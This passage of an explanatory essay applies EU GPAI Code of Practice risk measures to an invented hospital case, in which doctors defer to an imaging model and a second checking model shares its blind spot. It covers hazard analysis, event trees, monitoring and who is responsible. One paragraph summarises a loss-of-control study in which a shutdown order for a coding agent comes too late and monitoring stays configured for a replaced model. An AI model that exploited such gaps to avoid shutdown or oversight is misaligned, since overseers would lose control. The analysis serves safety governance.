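The control structure can extend well beyond the technology. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms in the public sector, describes a control structure that includes staff with discretion, ways to challenge a decision, service agreements and regulation. The provider in the hospital case could therefore treat a missing contract clause as a cause of a hazard, just as it would a software fault.

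In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and a colleague apply STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they based on public documents from real ones. They describe how an order to shut down the agent could come too late even if no part of the system breaks, either because the decision procedure is slow or because a warning doesn't arrive in time.

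Some of the researchers' other findings, from a method that studies how ordinary variations in work combine, also apply to the hospitals. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. The researchers expect this even from careful reviewers with enough time. A hospital could reduce the problem by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the model's output. The researchers also describe what can happen when a company replaces a model overnight but leaves its monitoring set up for the old one.

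STPA could help providers find more hazards, but there is still little evidence that it does so for AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published safety argument and concluded that it can find causes that less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents it as one approach among many and doesn't compare it with the others. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably find different hazards. They chose not to rank the hazards they found because estimating severity and likelihood would require operational data that companies don't publish.

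A thorough analysis can also create false confidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, warns that people may assume a system is safe because it passed an analysis. If the provider left the second company's model off its map, the analysis could miss the shared error even if the rest of it were flawless.

### Estimating the risk with an event tree

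Nuclear engineers used event trees in the 1970s to estimate the probability of serious reactor accidents. Measure 3.4 allows ratings such as "moderate" as well as numbers, but numbers make it easier to see which assumption matters most. For the hospitals, the tree reduces to one line:

undetected errors = cases × error rate × share doctors miss × share the second model misses

The table works through this with invented figures.

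| Assumption | Errors a month | Source that moved the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The model errs on 3% of 50,000 cases | 1,500 | Known inadequacy, multiplied by the scale of deployment |
| Doctors review carefully and catch 80% | 300 remain | Deployment context |
| Doctors defer to the model and catch only 40% | 900 remain | Deployment context |
| A second model checks those 900 | 576 remain | Interactions with other AI models |
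| The true error rate could be as high as 9% | 576 to 1,728 remain | Limits of explainability |

Weaker review triples the number of remaining errors, from 300 to 900, with the same model. Experiments on human review give some reason to expect reviewers to defer to the model, so the provider shouldn't assume the lower figure without testing it.

The second model shares the first one's blind spot for 60% of the 900 errors, so it misses all 540 of those. It also misses 10% of the other 360, or 36, for a total of 576. Without the shared blind spot, it would have missed 10% of all 900, or 90, so the blind spot accounts for 486 of the 576 missed errors. The hospitals are still better off with the second model than without it.

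Poor explainability adds no errors in this calculation, but it makes the error rate less certain. The provider measured 3% on its test scans but doesn't know which features of a scan the model relies on. If the model relies on something that differs between the test scans and the hospitals' scans, such as a scanner's settings, the true rate could be much higher. At 9%, every figure in the calculation triples, which puts the top of the range at 1,728. The provider has no evidence that the rate is that high, but it can't rule it out.

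The provider can use the same calculation to compare remedies. If doctors went back to catching 80% of errors, the 576 would fall to 192. If the second model were replaced with one that shared the blind spot in only 20% of cases, the 576 would fall to 252. Better review would help slightly more, although it might cost more.

### Where the probabilities come from

Where no data exist, the provider can ask experts to estimate the missing probabilities. Murray and colleagues have experts make estimates separately, discuss them as a group, and then revise them. The researchers then combine the revised figures. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

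The simulation is useful because combining all the extremes would give the provider a range too wide to be much use. Suppose the error rate might be 3% to 9%, doctors might catch 40% to 80% of errors, and the second model might share the blind spot in 30% to 80% of the remainder. The total could then be anywhere from 111 to 2,214. With a simulation, the provider could estimate how likely the total is to exceed, say, 1,000.

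But the result depends on how the inputs are related. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. In the hospital case, the errors that doctors miss are probably subtle ones, which the second model is also more likely to miss. If the models share a blind spot in 60% of all errors but in 80% of those that get past doctors, 738 errors remain instead of 576. The provider should therefore test the second model on the errors that doctors missed.

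Expert estimates have been most useful where there is little historical data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US nuclear regulator, which uses them to assess the risks of power plants. In AI, researchers have mostly applied the approach to cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely an attacker is to complete a particular step of an attack using a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), puts similar questions to human experts and to language models acting as experts.

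Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they showed to a cybersecurity expert, to check that the expert was paying attention. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one expert spotting false figures doesn't show that experts' own estimates are accurate. Using language models as experts solves the shortage of people who understand both AI and the field in question, but Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

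For the hospitals, the provider can measure how many planted errors doctors catch and how many errors the two models share, so it doesn't need experts to estimate these numbers. It could instead ask them questions such as how often a wrong reading leads to lasting harm.

Even with more accurate probabilities, the event tree can miss accidents that don't come from failed parts and a clear triggering event. Carlucci and colleagues set such trees aside for this reason. In the hospital case, patients could be harmed even if the model stays within its documented error rate, the doctors follow the rules, and the second model works as advertised. The example tree includes the shared blind spot only because somebody had already thought of it, which is a reason to do the STPA first.

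### Whether the hospital errors are a systemic risk

The provider can't tell from a total of 576 undetected errors a month alone whether the risk is systemic. It also needs to know how many errors doctors would make without AI and how serious the errors are. If doctors without AI would make 2,000 errors on the same cases, the software prevents harm even at the top of the range. Severity matters because a reading that delays a routine check-up by a month counts the same in the tree as one that misses a stroke.

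Who the errors affect and when they occur also matters. If they fall mostly on one group of patients, they may pose a risk to fundamental rights that the total doesn't show. Hospitals may also run out of specialists to deal with the errors if they come in bursts after each update. The variance formula shows how a steady average can hide these bursts.

Under the Act's definition, the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. In this case, that depends on whether doctors check a more capable model's output less carefully. If they catch 80% of an older model's errors but only 40% of the new model's, the new model's capability is part of the reason that 900 errors remain instead of 300. The provider could test this by giving doctors both models and comparing how carefully they check the output.

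The remaining condition, that the risk can spread along the value chain, is easier to meet because one software company can bring the same model to many hospitals. A provider could reasonably conclude that the risk is systemic if the errors are severe and deference to the model grows with its capability. If neither is true, the errors still matter to patients and to regulators of medical products, but they may fall outside Article 55.

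### Monitoring after release

The Code treats monitoring as part of risk analysis because it supplies evidence for the next assessment. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects once it is on the market. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for finding faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including any written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

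For the hospitals, monitoring can narrow the range that poor explainability left open. Suppose specialists recheck a random 500 of the 50,000 cases each month without seeing the model's reading. They would expect to find about six undetected errors if the total is 576, and about 17 if it is 1,728. One month of checks would usually be enough to distinguish between these totals, even if nobody could explain the errors. Some errors become apparent only when a patient falls ill, so the provider should also follow up on a sample of cases later.

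The provider should also watch the conditions around the model. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking reviewers' workload, how long it takes to act on a warning, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up. For example, a fall in the time doctors spend on each scan could be an early sign that errors will rise.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Providers can most easily neglect the deployment context when setting the risk tiers that Measure 4.1 requires. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", while propensities, risk estimates and other suitable measures are optional.

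Providers can skew an estimate of how carefully doctors will work more easily than a capability score. A sensible compromise is to let a model's capabilities set its minimum risk tier and allow deployment context to raise that tier but not lower it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists impact and reach among the factors that determine risk tiers, so this wouldn't be unusual.

For risks other than the four compulsory ones, the Code also lets providers use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In the hospital case, the provider could instead set a maximum number of serious undetected errors. It should consult doctors, patients' groups and health authorities when choosing this number. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that deciding what is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and should involve finding out what society accepts.

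The provider must then add a safety margin, which under the Code has to allow for changes in the sources of risk, weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that may stop working. Suppose the agreed limit is 1,000 errors a month. The estimate of 576 is below it, but the true figure could be 1,728, so the provider shouldn't approve full release based on the lower estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that many risk models cover only some possible scenarios and so give a lower bound, which means the margin may need to be larger still.

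A provider that doesn't meet the limit could still start with 10,000 cases a month, for which the high estimate is about 346 errors, and expand if the monthly recheck supports the lower error rate. The Code lists this kind of gradual release as an example of a safety measure. It exposes fewer people, but each patient faces the same risk as before, so the provider also needs a reason to think the software is better for these patients than the alternative.

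### Reporting assumptions and reassessing them

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to explain the provider's uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must also explain why the risk is acceptable, describe the safety margin, and list foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. The provider can connect the two requirements by stating what would show that each assumption is wrong.

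| Assumption | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals process 50,000 relevant cases a month | Figures from the software company | Rapid growth, or use on other kinds of scan |
| Doctors catch at least 40% of errors | Tests with planted errors | Hospitals cut the time for each scan |
| The second model shares the blind spot in 60% of the remaining errors | A joint test on the same scans | Either company replaces its model |
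| The true error rate is no higher than 9% | Tests and the monthly recheck | The recheck finds more errors than expected |

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers make many such judgements, including when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The criticism only partly applies to signatories, because they already have to keep a record of key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request. But the public doesn't see that record, and the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

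Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Such grounds include new tools, material changes in use, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe agreed that updates should happen in response to new evidence, not only on a schedule.

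The Code also requires an update every six months for a provider's most capable models unless, for example, the model hasn't changed. But the hospital figures can change even when the provider's model doesn't. Suppose the second company rebuilds its checking software on the first company's model, and the two then share a blind spot for 95% of the errors that reach the check. The number of undetected errors would rise from 576 to about 860. The assessment would be out of date, but the provider might have no way of knowing.

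### What providers can't see downstream

The provider's logs may show how many scans pass through the model, but not which readings were wrong, how many errors doctors corrected, or what the second model's output was. That information is in the hospitals' records and with the other companies. If the provider has published the model's weights, it may not even know how many hospitals use the model. The Code allows for this by requiring a description of how AI systems integrate the model only as far as the provider knows.

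Contracts can fill part of the gap. In a recital on cooperation, Samwald and colleagues suggest agreements with downstream providers to share information about systemic risk. An agreement with the hospitals could require monthly totals of cases and corrected readings, notice before anyone changes the review rules or the second model, and permission for an occasional joint test. Totals would be enough for the event tree, so the provider wouldn't need patients' records. But a large customer may refuse such terms, and a small one may have nobody to collect the figures. In either case, the provider should assume less favourable values or limit what that customer can do with the model.

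The Code also requires signatories to tell downstream providers and users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. These channels only work for errors that someone notices. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading won't report it, so the provider still needs the random recheck.

People may also keep quiet because a report could expose them to a lawsuit. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks in good faith, and a neutral organisation to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation safety. Such an organisation could be especially useful for shared errors, because competitors have little reason to show each other where their models fail.

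Outside evaluators can help if they have the right access. Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to allow embedded evaluation, and on 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on it in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their findings. These are still open questions, not requirements. Embedded evaluators would still need the hospitals' cooperation to see how doctors use the software. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation shouldn't audit a provider it also sells services to.

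### Who should answer for the remaining risk

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk within the provider into four parts. In the hospital case, a board committee could oversee the process, and the head of product could own and manage the risk. A chief risk officer would support and monitor that work, and internal auditors would check whether the arrangement works. The Code presumes that the provider has met this measure only if the risk officer is not in charge of the products that create the risk.

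On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these rules. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. It also covers the requirements to give responsible staff enough money, people, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

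A provider should check in particular who can reduce or stop a deployment. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found someone with authority to expand a model's use inside a company, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. Companies may have given someone this authority without saying so publicly. In the hospital case, the provider should name a person who can suspend the software for one type of scanner, and tell the hospitals how to reach that person.

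Responsibility is harder to divide between organisations. A fair division would depend on what each one can control. The provider should be responsible for the model's error rate and for telling customers where the model fails, the software company for how it presents the readings, and the hospital for giving doctors enough time to check them. But each hospital might see only one or two errors from the older scanner and dismiss them as bad luck. The provider is better placed to collect reports from all the hospitals and recognise a pattern, so it should be responsible for looking for one, even though it doesn't control the hospitals.

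The shared blind spot is the problem that companies are least likely to take responsibility for, because each can truthfully say that its own model performs as documented. The first provider should at least test its model against the checking models it knows hospitals use. If a competitor won't cooperate, the AI Office may be able to obtain information from both companies, provided both models fall under its rules.
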